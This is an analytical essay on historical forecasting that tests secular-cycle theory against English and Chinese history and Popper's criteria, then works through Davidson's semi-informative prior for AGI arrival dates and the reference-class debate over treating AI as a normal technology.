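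By the middle of the fifteenth century that income had gone too. England had lost almost all its territory in France by 1451, and the crown owed £372,000, more than twice its debt in 1433. Nobles kept private armies and fought each other in local feuds, which merged into civil war in 1455. When the war ended in 1485, the ruling class was about a third as large as it had been in the early fourteenth century, and the population was growing again.

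This sequence fits the theory well, but it also involved a plague, a changing climate and a foreign war, none of which appears in the equations.

### What had to stay fixed

For such a cycle to repeat, at least three conditions have to stay roughly the same. Land has to limit the food supply, because otherwise a growing population might not become poorer. Farming methods have to improve slowly enough for population to catch up with the gains. The state also has to depend on similar revenues in each cycle, since its budget determines when it fails. These conditions appear in the model as constants such as K, C and β.

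None of these conditions was constant. The share of England's arable land under crops rose from about half in the eleventh century, as Alexander assumes, to 60 per cent in the fifteenth. Royal estates provided 60 per cent of state revenue in 1086 but only 5 per cent under Edward III (ruled 1327–1377), who relied on taxes. A cycle occurred despite these changes, so the conditions only needed to be stable compared with the changes in population.

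China has a much longer record, and conditions there sometimes changed abruptly. Turchin describes its population over two thousand years as "clearly nonstationary", meaning that the pattern of variation itself changed. Until the eleventh century, population peaked at 50 to 60 million in one dynasty after another. Chinese farmers then settled the south more densely and adopted new high-yielding rice varieties, and the peaks doubled to 100 to 120 million. In the eighteenth century the population began a rapid rise that took it past 400 million and eventually past a billion.

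Turchin therefore analysed only the period from 201 BCE to 960 CE, when conditions were fairly steady. This is reasonable for studying how a cycle works, but he could choose the period because he knew how long the conditions had lasted. A Chinese official in the year 1000 had the same record of earlier peaks but could not have known from it that the next ones would be twice as high.

### Popper's test

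Popper's explanation of why astronomers can predict eclipses provides a test of the commenter's contrast. Long-range forecasts need a system that is "well isolated, stationary, and recurrent" because the forecaster has to know that the conditions named in a scientific law will be met, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains.

The solar system passes this test, but agrarian England does not. It was not isolated, because the plague came from abroad and war with France prolonged the crisis. It was not strictly stationary either, since farming slowly improved. Its history was recurrent only in outline: its population rose and fell more than once, but the collapse after 1640 was much milder than the one in the fourteenth century.

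Technology meets these conditions less well than agrarian cycles do. AI development is not isolated, because it depends on chip factories, investors and governments. It is also not stationary, because each advance changes what engineers can do next. The invention of AGI is not recurrent, although parts of the process, such as building a new generation of chips, do recur.

The test therefore supports the commenter's view that agrarian societies are easier to forecast than technology, though the two differ only in degree. Applied strictly, the test rules out long-range forecasts of both.

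Popper also distinguished universal laws from statements about trends, which describe what happened in a particular place and period. For example, England's population tripled between 1086 and 1300. Extrapolating that growth to 1377 would have given almost 9 million people, but that year's poll tax indicates 2.5 to 3 million. The growth lasted only while there was spare land and no plague.

Popper gave technical progress as one example of a trend that people mistake for a law. By his definition, Moore's law is a trend rather than a law. To turn it into a conditional prediction, a forecaster would have to state the conditions that keep the number of transistors on a chip doubling, such as investment and room to make them smaller.

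The theory of secular cycles tries to go beyond trends by making its central claims conditional: if population outgrows the land while farming methods stay the same, wages will fall and elites will multiply. Popper's critics have argued that such claims could be laws. The philosopher Hudelson, for example, contends that Popper never showed that laws of social development are impossible or unknowable. Even if Hudelson is right, a law about societies limited by land applies only while that limit holds.

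### How strong the evidence is

A common doubt about secular cycles is that there are too few of them. Turchin and Nefedov examine England, France, Russia and ancient Rome. Alexander quotes a count of more than 40 cycles in Eurasia and North Africa, but few of them have good records. In *Secular Cycles and Millennial Trends*, Korotayev, Zinkina and Andreev (2016) tested predictions on nine cycles and found strong correlations, such as between fast population growth and territorial expansion. For that test they relied almost entirely on China because it was the only region in their study with direct population figures. Successive Chinese dynasties shared land, institutions and census methods, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated countries would.

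The dates of the cycles are also flexible. Turchin and Nefedov concede that all their break points are arbitrary to some extent. They date the two English cycles to 1150–1485 and 1485–1730, while Alexander prefers 1070–1485 and 1485–1690. By Alexander's dates, the first cycle lasted 415 years and the second 205. A forecaster who knew the theory in 1500 could not have used it to predict the date of the next collapse to within a century.

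The choice of dates also affects the results. Political unrest should be worse in the declining half of each cycle. When Alexander compared the halves of these two English cycles, the difference was just statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level with his own dates, but not with Turchin and Nefedov's. The result became much clearer when he added an earlier and a later cycle. However, he had used outbreaks of unrest to help date those two cycles, so the test was partly circular.

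Alexander also looked for regular rhythms in a thousand years of English unrest. The strongest had a period of about 79 years, and he found no sign of one lasting several centuries. Turchin and Nefedov call the shorter rhythm the "fathers and sons" cycle, in which turbulent and peaceful spells alternate. The long cycle does appear in how the outbreaks ended. The king kept his throne in all four outbreaks in the rising half of a cycle, while all three in the declining half of the Plantagenet cycle ended with a king deposed and killed.

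The Black Death explains so much of the fall in population that the internal causes may have mattered little. Turchin and Nefedov accept that the plague was an outside shock but argue that the population would probably have declined anyway, though more slowly and by less. Some evidence supports this, as the number of men recorded on manors in Essex fell by 30 per cent between 1300 and 1340, before the plague arrived. But the famine years had unusually cold and wet weather, so even this early decline had an outside cause.

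The cause of the slow recovery is also disputed. By 1400 wages were high and land was plentiful, yet the population did not start growing again for most of a century. Turchin and Nefedov blame disorder, which made some land too dangerous to farm. Alexander found that unrest was fairly low between 1330 and 1420, yet the population still did not recover. He calculated that further plague outbreaks a decade apart, each killing 13 per cent of the population, could account for the late fourteenth-century decline without any disorder.

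His model fits the population figures closely, but it could still be wrong about why the population collapsed. With six adjustable values, it had an average error of 4.6 per cent between 1086 and 1750, slightly better than a purely mathematical curve with ten. But it leaves out plague and attributes the plague deaths to a bankrupt state. It reproduces the collapse because Alexander chose K to match the low population that followed.

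Some scholars reject the starting point, that medieval economies in Eurasia were Malthusian. *Modeling Malthusian Dynamics in Pre-industrial Societies* recounts that most economic historians used to accept this, but that many began to dispute it after a 2002 study by Lee and Anderson. The debate is about how far wages fell when population grew. Turchin and Nefedov find an almost perfect inverse relationship between wages and population in England before the mid-fourteenth century. If the relationship was much weaker elsewhere, English history is a poor guide to other agrarian societies.

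### Whether the cycles gave warning of their end

Korotayev and colleagues date the end of the cycles to the early nineteenth century, when Europe and North America began to escape the limits that Malthus had described in his 1798 essay.

Industrialisation removed the conditions that had driven the cycle. Alexander explains that in an agrarian economy, the amount of cultivated land fixes the demand for labour, so wages fall as the number of workers grows. In an industrial economy, a larger population also buys more goods, and making them requires more workers. Wages, inequality and the size of the elite therefore no longer depend on population in a predictable way.

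England showed an early sign that its population cycle would end. In Alexander's fit, the population that the country could support without a functioning state rose from 1.65 million in the Middle Ages to 4.75 million under the Tudors and Stuarts. Wheat yields had more than doubled, and farmers were leaving less land fallow. After 1690 he puts the figure at 6.44 million, more than England's actual population at the time. From then on, even a complete collapse of the state would not have reduced the population, so the model no longer produces a cycle.

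Learning this required looking at the productivity of farming, one of the conditions behind the cycles, rather than counting earlier cycles. Even the evidence from productivity was ambiguous. In eleventh-century China, the population had also approached its old ceiling, and undernourishment and rebellions were increasing. Better farming prevented a collapse there too. But the improvement stopped, and the cycles resumed at a higher level, with peaks averaging 113 million. An observer in England in 1700 could have cited the Chinese case as a reason to expect the cycles to continue.

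Korotayev and colleagues give a further reason why rising yields were a poor signal. Innovations that let the land feed more people tended to come late in the growth phase, when land was becoming scarce. Before industrialisation, such innovations were part of the repeating pattern and usually only delayed the collapse, though innovation eventually ended the pattern.

Someone who used the theory in 1797 to forecast trouble in Britain would have seemed right for fifty years. The navy mutinied that year, Ireland rebelled the next, and mass protests for the vote alarmed the government as late as 1848. But the state did not collapse, Parliament passed reforms that might once have taken a civil war, and the population kept growing.

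This is a problem for the commenter's contrast. Agrarian history was about as repetitive as history gets, yet it gave little help in predicting an unprecedented change in technology, the kind of event AGI forecasters ask about. That failure supports the commenter's doubts about extending old patterns. It also partly supports the advice to study the underlying process, since the best clue was in crop yields. But anyone who noticed that clue would still have had to judge whether yields would keep improving.

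### A forecast for an industrial country

Turchin has tried to apply the theory to a society where land no longer limits the food supply. In a 2010 letter to *Nature*, he forecast that political instability would grow in the United States and western Europe over the following decade, peaking in the United States around 2020. His model combined three pressures from the older theory: falling living standards among ordinary people, competition within the elite, and a weak state. He developed the American case at length in *A Structural-Demographic Analysis of American History* (2013).

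In a 2020 retrospective, Turchin and Korotayev compared the forecast with international data on political events and found that anti-government demonstrations and riots had increased sharply in the United States and several western European countries. This supports the theory, because Turchin had made the prediction publicly ten years earlier and it could have been wrong. It is also evidence against Alexander's view that the old relationships stopped holding with industrialisation, at least for the relationships between inequality, elites and unrest.

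It is still only one forecast, and the countries it covers are not independent cases, because the 2008 financial crisis affected them all. The forecaster also helped grade the forecast. A rise in unrest after a severe recession is not very surprising, so the result would be more persuasive if the theory had also identified in advance some countries where unrest would not rise. A study published in 2020 could not show that unrest had peaked that year.

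The theory is not designed to give exact dates. *Research Framework*, a page on Turchin's website, uses Goldstone's comparison between revolutions and earthquakes. Pressure builds slowly and can be measured, but a sudden trigger determines when the revolution or earthquake happens. A forecaster of unrest can at least compare the current pressure with the levels before earlier revolutions, but there is no earlier AGI to show how much computing power or research would be enough.

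## Estimating AGI's arrival from the record of other ambitious technologies

The history of other ambitious technologies gives forecasters some idea of how long AGI might take to develop, even though nobody has any experience of developing it. Car insurers reason in the same way when an eighteen-year-old asks for cover on the day she passes her test. She has no accident record because she has never driven alone, so the insurer sets a price from the record of other new drivers.

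### Cases that can trade places

In the 1930s the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti worked out what the insurer has to assume. He called cases *exchangeable* for a person if swapping them would not change the probabilities that person assigns. If the insurer covers ten new drivers who are exchangeable, it must give "only Anna and Ben crash this year" the same probability as "only Carla and David crash this year", because the probability depends on how many drivers crash and not on which ones.

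Exchangeable cases need not be independent. If eight of the ten drivers crash, the insurer will charge an eleventh driver more, because their accidents are evidence about her. De Finetti proved that anyone who regards an endless series of yes-or-no events as exchangeable must assign probabilities as if every event had the same unknown chance, p, with their belief spread over the possible values of p. Each result shifts that belief, and so changes the forecast for the next case.

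Exchangeability is a judgement, and records of other cases cannot prove it. If the insurer learns that Anna delivers pizzas by motorcycle, it can no longer treat her and Carla as exchangeable, however many accidents it has on file.

Forecasting AGI from the record of other ambitious projects requires judging that AGI is similar enough to them for their history to be relevant. It also requires judging that the years of AI research are similar enough to one another for each year without AGI to count equally as evidence.

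### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. His answer, the *rule of succession*, assumes that the sun has the same unknown chance p of rising each day, and that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely before any observations. The same reasoning applies to years in which nobody builds AGI.

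Imagine a line one metre long with a mark placed on it at random, p metres from the left end. Each year, a new point lands at random on the line. The year is a success if the point lands to the left of the mark, which happens with probability p.

After n years of failure, the mark lies to the left of all n points. The mark and the points all landed at random, so each of the n + 1 is equally likely to be leftmost. The chance of n failures in a row is therefore 1/(n + 1), and the chance of n + 1 failures in a row is 1/(n + 2). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that, after n failures, the next year also brings failure, which is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The chance of success in the next year is therefore 1/(n + 2).

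Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, began with this rule. He counted from 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College founded the field of AI, so there had been 64 years of failure by the end of 2020. The rule then gives a chance of 1/66 for 2021. The chance of failing in all 16 years to the end of 2036 is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81. Everything cancels except 65/81, or 0.80, which leaves a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2036. (He chose 2036 because the head of Open Philanthropy, which published his report, had made a forecast in 2016 about the following 20 years.)

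Davidson considers 20 per cent too high because the rule starts out absurdly optimistic. Before any evidence, it gives a 50 per cent chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91 per cent chance within ten years. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, and people knew this in 1956. The initial optimism keeps the forecast too high even after 64 years without AGI.

The rule also gives different answers depending on how one divides up time, even when nothing about AI research changes. The chance of AGI within the first ten years rises from 91 to 99 per cent if each month counts as a trial, and falls to 83 per cent if each trial lasts two years.

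### The four inputs

To solve these problems, Davidson turned the assumptions hidden in Laplace's rule into four inputs that a forecaster has to choose.

The *first-trial probability*, written here as 1/N, is the chance of success in the first year of effort. Laplace's rule sets N at 2, while Davidson's central value for N is 300.

The number of *virtual successes*, which are imagined successes added to the real record, determines how quickly failures lower the forecast. Laplace's rule adds one virtual success and one virtual failure. With one virtual success and N − 1 virtual failures, the chance of success in the first year is 1/N, and after n years of failure it is 1/(N + n). With v virtual successes and the same first-year chance, the chance after n years of failure is 1/(N + n/v), so each failure lowers the forecast more when v is smaller.

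For example, suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and 50 years pass without success. With one virtual success, the annual chance falls to 1/150. With a tenth of a virtual success, it falls to 1/600. Davidson finds this change much too large, because 50 failures are not very surprising when the annual chance was only 1/100. With ten virtual successes, it falls only to 1/105. He prefers to use between 0.5 and 1 virtual successes. The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, who reviewed his report, noted that if AGI clearly belonged to one reference class whose members were all about equally hard, a forecaster could be confident of its difficulty and use more virtual successes.

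The *start date* is the point from which failures count. With N at 300, moving it from 1956 to 2000 raises the chance of AGI by 2036 only from 4.2 to 4.8 per cent. Davidson considers 2000 because, by one estimate, the price of a computer as powerful as the brain first fell to a billion dollars at about that time. Starting in 5000 BC, on the argument that people have wanted to automate their work since then, would reduce the chance to 0.22 per cent if every year counted equally. But an ancient year should count less than a modern one, because technology advanced so slowly for most of that time. When Davidson weighted the years by technological progress, everything before 1956 amounted to about 139 modern years, and the chance was 3.1 per cent.

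The *trial definition* says what counts as one attempt. In the simplest version of the model, a trial is a calendar year.

With one virtual success, these choices lead to a short formula. The chance of failure next year is (N + n − 1)/(N + n), the chance of failure the year after that is (N + n)/(N + n + 1), and so on. When one multiplies m of these fractions together, nearly everything cancels, leaving (N + n − 1)/(N + n + m − 1). The chance of at least one success in the next m years is therefore

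m/(N + n + m − 1).

With N = 300, n = 64 and m = 16, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/379, or 4.2 per cent, as in Davidson's results. If nobody builds AGI before the end of 2026, n becomes 70 and m becomes 10, and the chance by 2036 falls to 10/379, or 2.6 per cent.

| First-trial probability | Years for a 50% chance, counted from the start | Chance by 2036, as of the end of 2020 | Chance by 2036, if there is no AGI by the end of 2026 |
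|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1 | 20% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 49 | 12% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 99 | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 299 | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 999 | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| 1/3000 | 2,999 | 0.5% | 0.3% |

The drop from 4.2 to 2.6 per cent comes almost entirely from the shorter time left before 2036. Six more years without AGI reduce the annual chance only from 1/364 to 1/370. Over the 16 years after 2026, the chance is still 4.2 per cent.

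### Where the 300 comes from

The table shows how much depends on the first-trial probability. Davidson estimated it from four reference classes.

| Reference class | First-trial probability it suggests | How informative he finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to develop | Above 1/3000; about 1/300 on a conservative estimate and 1/50 on an optimistic one | Most informative |
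| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on stricter assumptions | Weakly informative |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

He listed 11 successes in the class of ambitious technologies, with a median completion time of 75 years. If AGI were simply a twelfth item on the list, N would be about 76, and the formula would give a 10 per cent chance by 2036. But the list leaves out efforts that failed, and AGI may be harder than most of the goals on it. His conservative estimate tries to correct for this bias by assuming a 25 per cent chance of success within a century of effort, which corresponds to N = 300.

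Davidson checks the method against the technologies that people were trying to build in 2020. He supposes that scientists were working on ten technologies that could transform society, and he expects fewer than 0.5 of them to arrive in a decade. If every such project received a high first-trial probability, the model would predict far more than that. He puts very little trust in the precise limits this argument gives.

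The class of transforming developments also gives an upper limit, because the chance of AGI arriving in a given year cannot exceed the chance that some development of comparable importance arrives. Davidson got the limit of 1/130 by assuming that two such developments have occurred in history, and that the chance of another in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress. Two cases are a very small sample, and he concedes that there may be no past development with an impact comparable to AGI's.

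The figure for mathematics comes from AI Impacts, which found that an open conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year of work. This figure has the best data of the four, but Davidson doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI.

He finds the class with the best data least relevant. The class he finds most relevant relies on a short list of successes, which also provides the only lower limit in the table. Someone who thinks AGI is far harder than anything on that list could accept the two upper limits and still choose 1/10,000.

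Davidson combined the classes by judgement and settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with a best guess of about 1/300, "perhaps higher". He calls all four arguments fairly weak and thinks people could reasonably differ from his figures by a factor of three or more. Tripling the 1/300 estimate raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2 per cent to 8.9 per cent, and dividing it by three lowers the chance to 1.6 per cent.

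Davidson's reviewers suggested other classes. One was ancient and extravagant ambitions, such as immortality, teleportation, flying to the moon and turning lead into gold cheaply. Another was based on how long technologies took to go from first idea to realisation, as with computers from Charles Babbage to Alan Turing, or flight from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers. He was not sure what probabilities these classes would give.

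Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated guide to the model, also concludes that the choice of classes makes a very large difference. The guide mistakenly gives the first-trial probability as 4 per cent, which is the resulting chance of AGI by 2036. A first-trial probability of 4 per cent would make N equal to 25 and raise that chance to 15 per cent.

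### Researchers and computing power as trials

Calendar years are hard to treat as exchangeable attempts to build AGI, because the number of people working on AI has grown so much. Davidson cites a count of 22,400 researchers who published work on AI in 2019, and supposes there were about ten in 1956.

He therefore also defined a trial as a 1 per cent increase in the total number of researcher-years so far. Under this definition, going from 1,000 to 1,010 researcher-years counts as much as going from 100,000 to 101,000. He derived it from an economic model of research:

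dA/dt = δLA^φ

A is the level of AI technology, dA/dt is how fast it rises, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent φ describes whether earlier progress makes further progress easier (φ above zero) or harder (φ below zero). If φ is less than 1, solving the equation makes A proportional to R^(1/(1−φ)), where R is the total of researcher-years. Each 1 per cent increase in R then raises A by a fixed percentage, which is 2.01 per cent if φ is 0.5. Davidson also assumes that each 1 per cent rise in A has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, which he acknowledges is debatable.

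So that he could still use the probabilities from his reference classes, he assumed that they describe a field growing at 4.3 per cent a year, the average for American research between 1930 and 2014. He put the growth of AI research at 11 per cent, mainly because the number of peer-reviewed papers had grown at about that rate for two decades. At 11 per cent, a field completes about 2.5 trials in the time a field growing at 4.3 per cent needs for one. The 64 years of failure therefore count as about 159 trials, and the 16 years to 2036 as about 40. The formula gives 40/(300 + 159 + 40 − 1), or 8 per cent, roughly double the figure for calendar years. Faster growth increases the number of both past failures and future trials, but when N is as large as 300, the added future trials have the larger effect.

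In the compute version, a trial is a 1 per cent increase in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to develop a single AI system. In 2020 that system was the language model GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10²³ operations and cost $4.6 million. Davidson assumed that the price of computation would fall a hundredfold by 2036, and that the largest project would then spend either $100 million or $100 billion.

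He also needed to know how much computation was equivalent to a given amount of research. Over seven years, better algorithms had reduced the computation needed for an image recognition test 44-fold, or about 5.5 halvings, while total researcher-years had roughly doubled. He therefore treated five doublings of computation as equivalent to one doubling of research. With N at 300, this gave a 7 per cent chance of AGI by 2036 with the lower spending and 13 per cent with the higher.

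Three other versions, based on how much computation brains or evolution used, gave higher figures. They use estimates of what intelligence requires, so they do not rely only on the history of other technologies. He gave the four versions equal weight, averaged over the two spending levels, and arrived at 15 per cent. The spending assumptions date from 2020, so anyone who applies this part of the model today should replace them.

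### Mixing the models

By this stage Davidson had central estimates of 4, 8 and 15 per cent, depending on the definition of a trial. He combined them by giving each model an initial weight and then adjusting the weights according to how well each model had predicted the failure to build AGI by 2020.

Davidson illustrates the idea with a button. A coin toss has determined whether the button makes a sound on 80 per cent of presses or on only 1 per cent. Someone who presses it once and hears nothing should raise the weight on the lower setting from 50 to 83 per cent, which reduces the chance of a sound on the next press from about 40 to 14 per cent. He shows that a person who leaves the weights unchanged will give two different answers to the same question, depending on how it is asked.

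With N at 300, AGI had an 18 per cent chance of arriving by 2020 under the model of AI research based on calendar years, and about a 35 per cent chance under the one based on researcher-years. Since AGI did not arrive by then, the weight on the researcher-year model should fall more than the weight on the calendar-year model.

In his central estimate, he initially gives each of the three trial definitions a weight of 30 per cent and assigns the remaining 10 per cent to the possibility that AGI is impossible. After updating, the chance of AGI is 7.5 per cent by 2036, which he rounds to 8, and 20 per cent by 2100.

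His range of 1 to 18 per cent comes from changing several inputs at once. For the low end he used a first-trial probability of 1/1000, ignored computation and started with a 20 per cent chance that AGI is impossible. For the high end he used 1/100, gave most of the weight to researcher-years and computation, and mostly counted failures from 2000 or later. This makes the range wider than varying a single assumption would, but it reflects one person's judgement of which inputs are reasonable rather than a statistical margin of error.

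If a forecaster allows for the possibility that AGI is impossible, a more optimistic first-trial probability can lower the forecast. Suppose someone starts with a 20 per cent chance that AGI is impossible and, for the remaining 80 per cent, treats each calendar year as a trial. A first-trial probability of 1/50 gives a 7.9 per cent chance of AGI by 2036, but 1/10 gives only 5.9 per cent. Someone who started at 1/10 should find 64 years of failure very surprising, and should now put the chance that AGI is impossible at 67 per cent. Davidson takes this as a reason to avoid first-trial probabilities above 1/20.

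### Whether a "first trial" means anything

One objection to treating years of AI research like coin tosses is that the work has to go through many stages, with later stages depending on earlier ones, so nobody could have built AGI in 1957. It is then unclear what the "probability of success in the first trial" describes. In de Finetti's terms, the years are not exchangeable, because moving the events of 2019 to 1957 would make no sense.

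Davidson discusses this objection in the report and at greater length in his reply to Hájek and Strasser's review. His other academic reviewers included the economist Robin Hanson and the computer scientist Joseph Halpern.

His main answer, in Appendix 12, is that one can drop the trials and keep the forecast. The model assigns a probability to each possible number of years that AGI might take. With one virtual success, the chance that it arrives in exactly year n is

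(N − 1)/((N + n − 2)(N + n − 1)).

A forecaster can adopt this curve directly, without supposing that anyone tossed a coin in 1957. N then describes how long AGI will probably take, because half of the probability falls within the first N − 1 years. Seen from 1956, an N of 300 gives AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2255 and about a 3 per cent chance of taking more than 10,000 years.

This gives N a clear meaning, but the shape of the curve could still be wrong, because it is highest in the first year, when success was least likely. To see how much this matters, Davidson built models in which AGI requires several separate achievements, keeping the chance of success within the first century at about 25 per cent. Requiring two achievements raised the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2 to 5.4 per cent, and requiring 100 raised it to 6.9 per cent, because these models give less probability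 to the early years and more to later ones. He also simulated models in which the steps have to come in order. After about 50 years, their annual chances were within a factor of two of the original model's.

He argues from these results that using another reasonable curve would change the answer by less than a factor of two. He admits that the argument is not conclusive and lists about a dozen types of curve that he had not examined properly.

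The agreement between the models also depends on not knowing how many achievements are still missing, since they assume only that at least one is. If we knew that only one was missing, Laplace's rule would give a 20 per cent chance of completing it by 2036. If we knew that three independent achievements were missing, applying the rule to each would give a chance of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent, of completing all three by then. Independence is a strong assumption, because it means that easily solving 997 of 1,000 problems would give us no evidence about the last three. Still, knowing how much work remains can affect the forecast far more than the shape of the curve.

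The objection therefore limits the model's use without refuting it. The model is still a reasonable way to spread probability over possible arrival dates for someone who does not know how far AI research has progressed.

### A prior, not a current forecast

Davidson imagines such a person, who went into isolation in 1956. Each year this person learns by message how many researchers work on AI, how much computation they use, and that nobody has built AGI yet. The 8 per cent is the probability this person should give in 2021. Statisticians call a probability formed before considering further evidence a *prior*. Davidson calls his "semi-informative" because it uses some knowledge of other technologies but no knowledge of how AI works.

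The model excludes what AI systems can do, how fast they are improving, what AI researchers expect, and any physical limits. It would give the same forecast for two worlds with the same number of researchers and computers, even if machines in one could barely add and machines in the other did most office work.

Davidson's model leaves out evidence about what AI systems can do. In 2021 this made its near-term chances of AGI too high, as he said at the time, because AI systems were so far from matching people at tasks such as running a company or doing scientific research that AGI within a few years seemed very unlikely. When he ruled out AGI before the end of 2025, his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 fell from 8 to 4.6 per cent. Now that those years have passed, 4.6 per cent is closer to what the model implies today. But it is not evidence against a forecast of AGI by 2030 that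 is based on recent progress, because the model excludes that progress by design.

Davidson also says that such a prior stops being useful when people can measure what fraction of the way they have come and how fast they are moving. They should then extrapolate from those measurements. He gives the number of transistors on a chip as an example. Whether anyone can measure progress towards AGI in this way is a separate question, but a forecaster who thinks it can be done should give Davidson's model little weight.

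The model is also probably insensitive to small changes in the definition of AGI, because judgements about "ambitious" technologies are too vague to reflect them. This is a serious drawback because definitions of AGI vary so much.

### Whether the missing experience is now in N

The model does take account of AI research's failure to produce AGI so far. If it counts calendar years from 1956 and assumes one virtual success, the chance of AGI by 2036 cannot exceed about 20 per cent, whatever the value of N. Without evidence about the AI systems themselves, 64 years of failure are enough to rule out high confidence that AGI will arrive by 2036.

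But those failures barely change the estimate of someone who expected AGI to be hard. With N at 300, they reduce the annual chance from 1/300 to 1/364, and it would take 300 years of failure to halve it. Davidson concludes that decades of failure alone cannot justify a chance much below 5 per cent. Anyone who gives a lower figure without other evidence must have thought from the start that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

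When N is in the hundreds or more, most of the forecast comes from N, which comes from other technologies. To that extent, the model turns our lack of experience with AGI into uncertainty about a single number. Someone who denies that AGI resembles any past project will not accept 1/300, and the mathematics gives them no reason to. De Finetti's theorem describes how to learn from exchangeable cases, but people have to decide which cases are exchangeable.

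The same problem appears when forecasters apply the method to something absurd. Davidson asks whether it would give too high a chance of finding the philosopher's stone, the substance alchemists hoped would turn lead into gold. He answers that one would choose a smaller first-trial probability, an earlier start date and a higher chance of impossibility. These choices are sensible, but they depend on already believing that alchemy does not work and that AGI is feasible, and the formula does not supply those beliefs. The belief about AGI has some support, since most relevant experts regard it as feasible in principle and the human brain shows that general intelligence can exist.

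Still, putting the disagreement into one number makes it more definite than trading examples such as the Wright brothers and flying cars does. A person who says N is 100 and a person who says it is 1,000 disagree about whether half of all projects like AGI would succeed within about a century or within about a millennium. Past projects provide some evidence on that, although it is poor. Even a forecaster who accepts the whole range Davidson considers defensible, from 1/3000 to 1/50, is limited to a chance of between 0.5 and 12 per cent by 2036 when a trial is a calendar year.

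It is harder to say whether the limits are right. Davidson suggested testing the method by collecting technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important in the twentieth century and checking whether the model would have given them suitable probabilities. He had not done this when he published. Such a test could answer the complaint that N is only a guess by showing that the method works for ambitious technologies in general, but it could not show that AGI is one of them.

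## Which past developments AGI should be compared with

Anyone who forecasts AGI from history, as Davidson did, has to decide which technologies it resembles. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. Every event belongs to many classes, and an outcome can be common in one and rare in another, so the forecast depends on which class the forecaster picks.

The nineteenth-century logician John Venn gave an example with invented figures. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. John Smith is English and has tuberculosis. By the first figure he should stay at home, and by the second he should go. If nobody has kept a record of English people with tuberculosis in Madeira, we cannot tell from the statistics whether he should go.

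In *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), Alan Hájek, one of Davidson's reviewers, argued that the problem arises for people who think of probability as a degree of belief as well as for those who define it as frequency. Both need a reason to rely on one of Venn's figures over the other. Hájek answers that probabilities are always conditional. Smith has one chance of benefiting given that he is English and another given that he has tuberculosis, but there is no unconditional probability that he will benefit. Hájek concedes that this leaves the practical problem unsolved, because Smith still has to decide whether to buy a ticket.

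AGI would be a technology with uses throughout the economy. It might also cause the next great acceleration in economic growth, and would be a kind of upheaval that did not occur in most centuries. All three descriptions could be true, but they lead to very different forecasts.

### Electricity and other general-purpose technologies

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI with electricity and the internet. They count even these as "normal" technologies, so calling AI "normal" means that its effects on the economy and society will take decades, not that it will matter little.

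Economists call steam, electricity and computing *general-purpose technologies* because people use them in most industries, keep improving them and build further inventions on them. Such technologies have tended to raise productivity long after they first appeared, as electric power did in American factories. DeLong's *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, following the economic historian Paul David, explains that after the dynamo appeared in the 1870s, manufacturers needed nearly half a century to develop the factory layouts, skills and business practices that made full use of it. Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn’t Technology Sped Up Productivity?* gives a similar figure of nearly 50 years for steam in the United States. It adds that productivity grew by less than 1.5 per cent a year in the 25 years after the electric motor and the internal combustion engine appeared. The growth rate doubled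 in 1915 and stayed high for ten years.

Narayanan and Kapoor also explain why they expect AI to progress slowly. *Lab vs. Life*, a post on the blog Second Thoughts that analyses their essay, sets out four stages. Researchers invent a method, developers turn it into products, people choose to use the products, and organisations, laws and habits change to suit them. Each stage depends on the one before, but developers also learn from users what to fix, so the early stages cannot get far ahead of the later ones. The chess program AlphaZero became better than any human after three hours of playing against itself, but Waymo took about twenty years to develop its self-driving cars because it had to prove each version on real roads. Narayanan and Kapoor think many valuable tasks are more like driving than chess.

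Narayanan and Kapoor also point to how little people were using AI. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) adds that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, fewer than 1 per cent of its users used one on any given day. These figures from the first few years of adoption show that AI had not yet transformed most work, but light early use is compatible with both slow and fast adoption later.

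The comparison is about AI's effects and does not provide a date for AGI. According to the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so a disappointing new model should not make anyone more sympathetic to their view.

Some critics reject the comparison with past technologies. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even the Industrial Revolution is too small a comparison. People could move to mental work when machines took over physical work, but it is unclear what they would move to if machines took over mental work as well.

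Economists can also choose different episodes from the history of productivity. Paul Krugman calls electrification a good choice but gives equal weight to two others. One is the boom after the Second World War, which did not come from radical new technology. The other is the information technology boom of the 1990s and 2000s, which ended disappointingly early. Someone who compared AI with the information technology boom would expect the gains from AI to be short-lived as well as late.

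### Accelerations in the world economy

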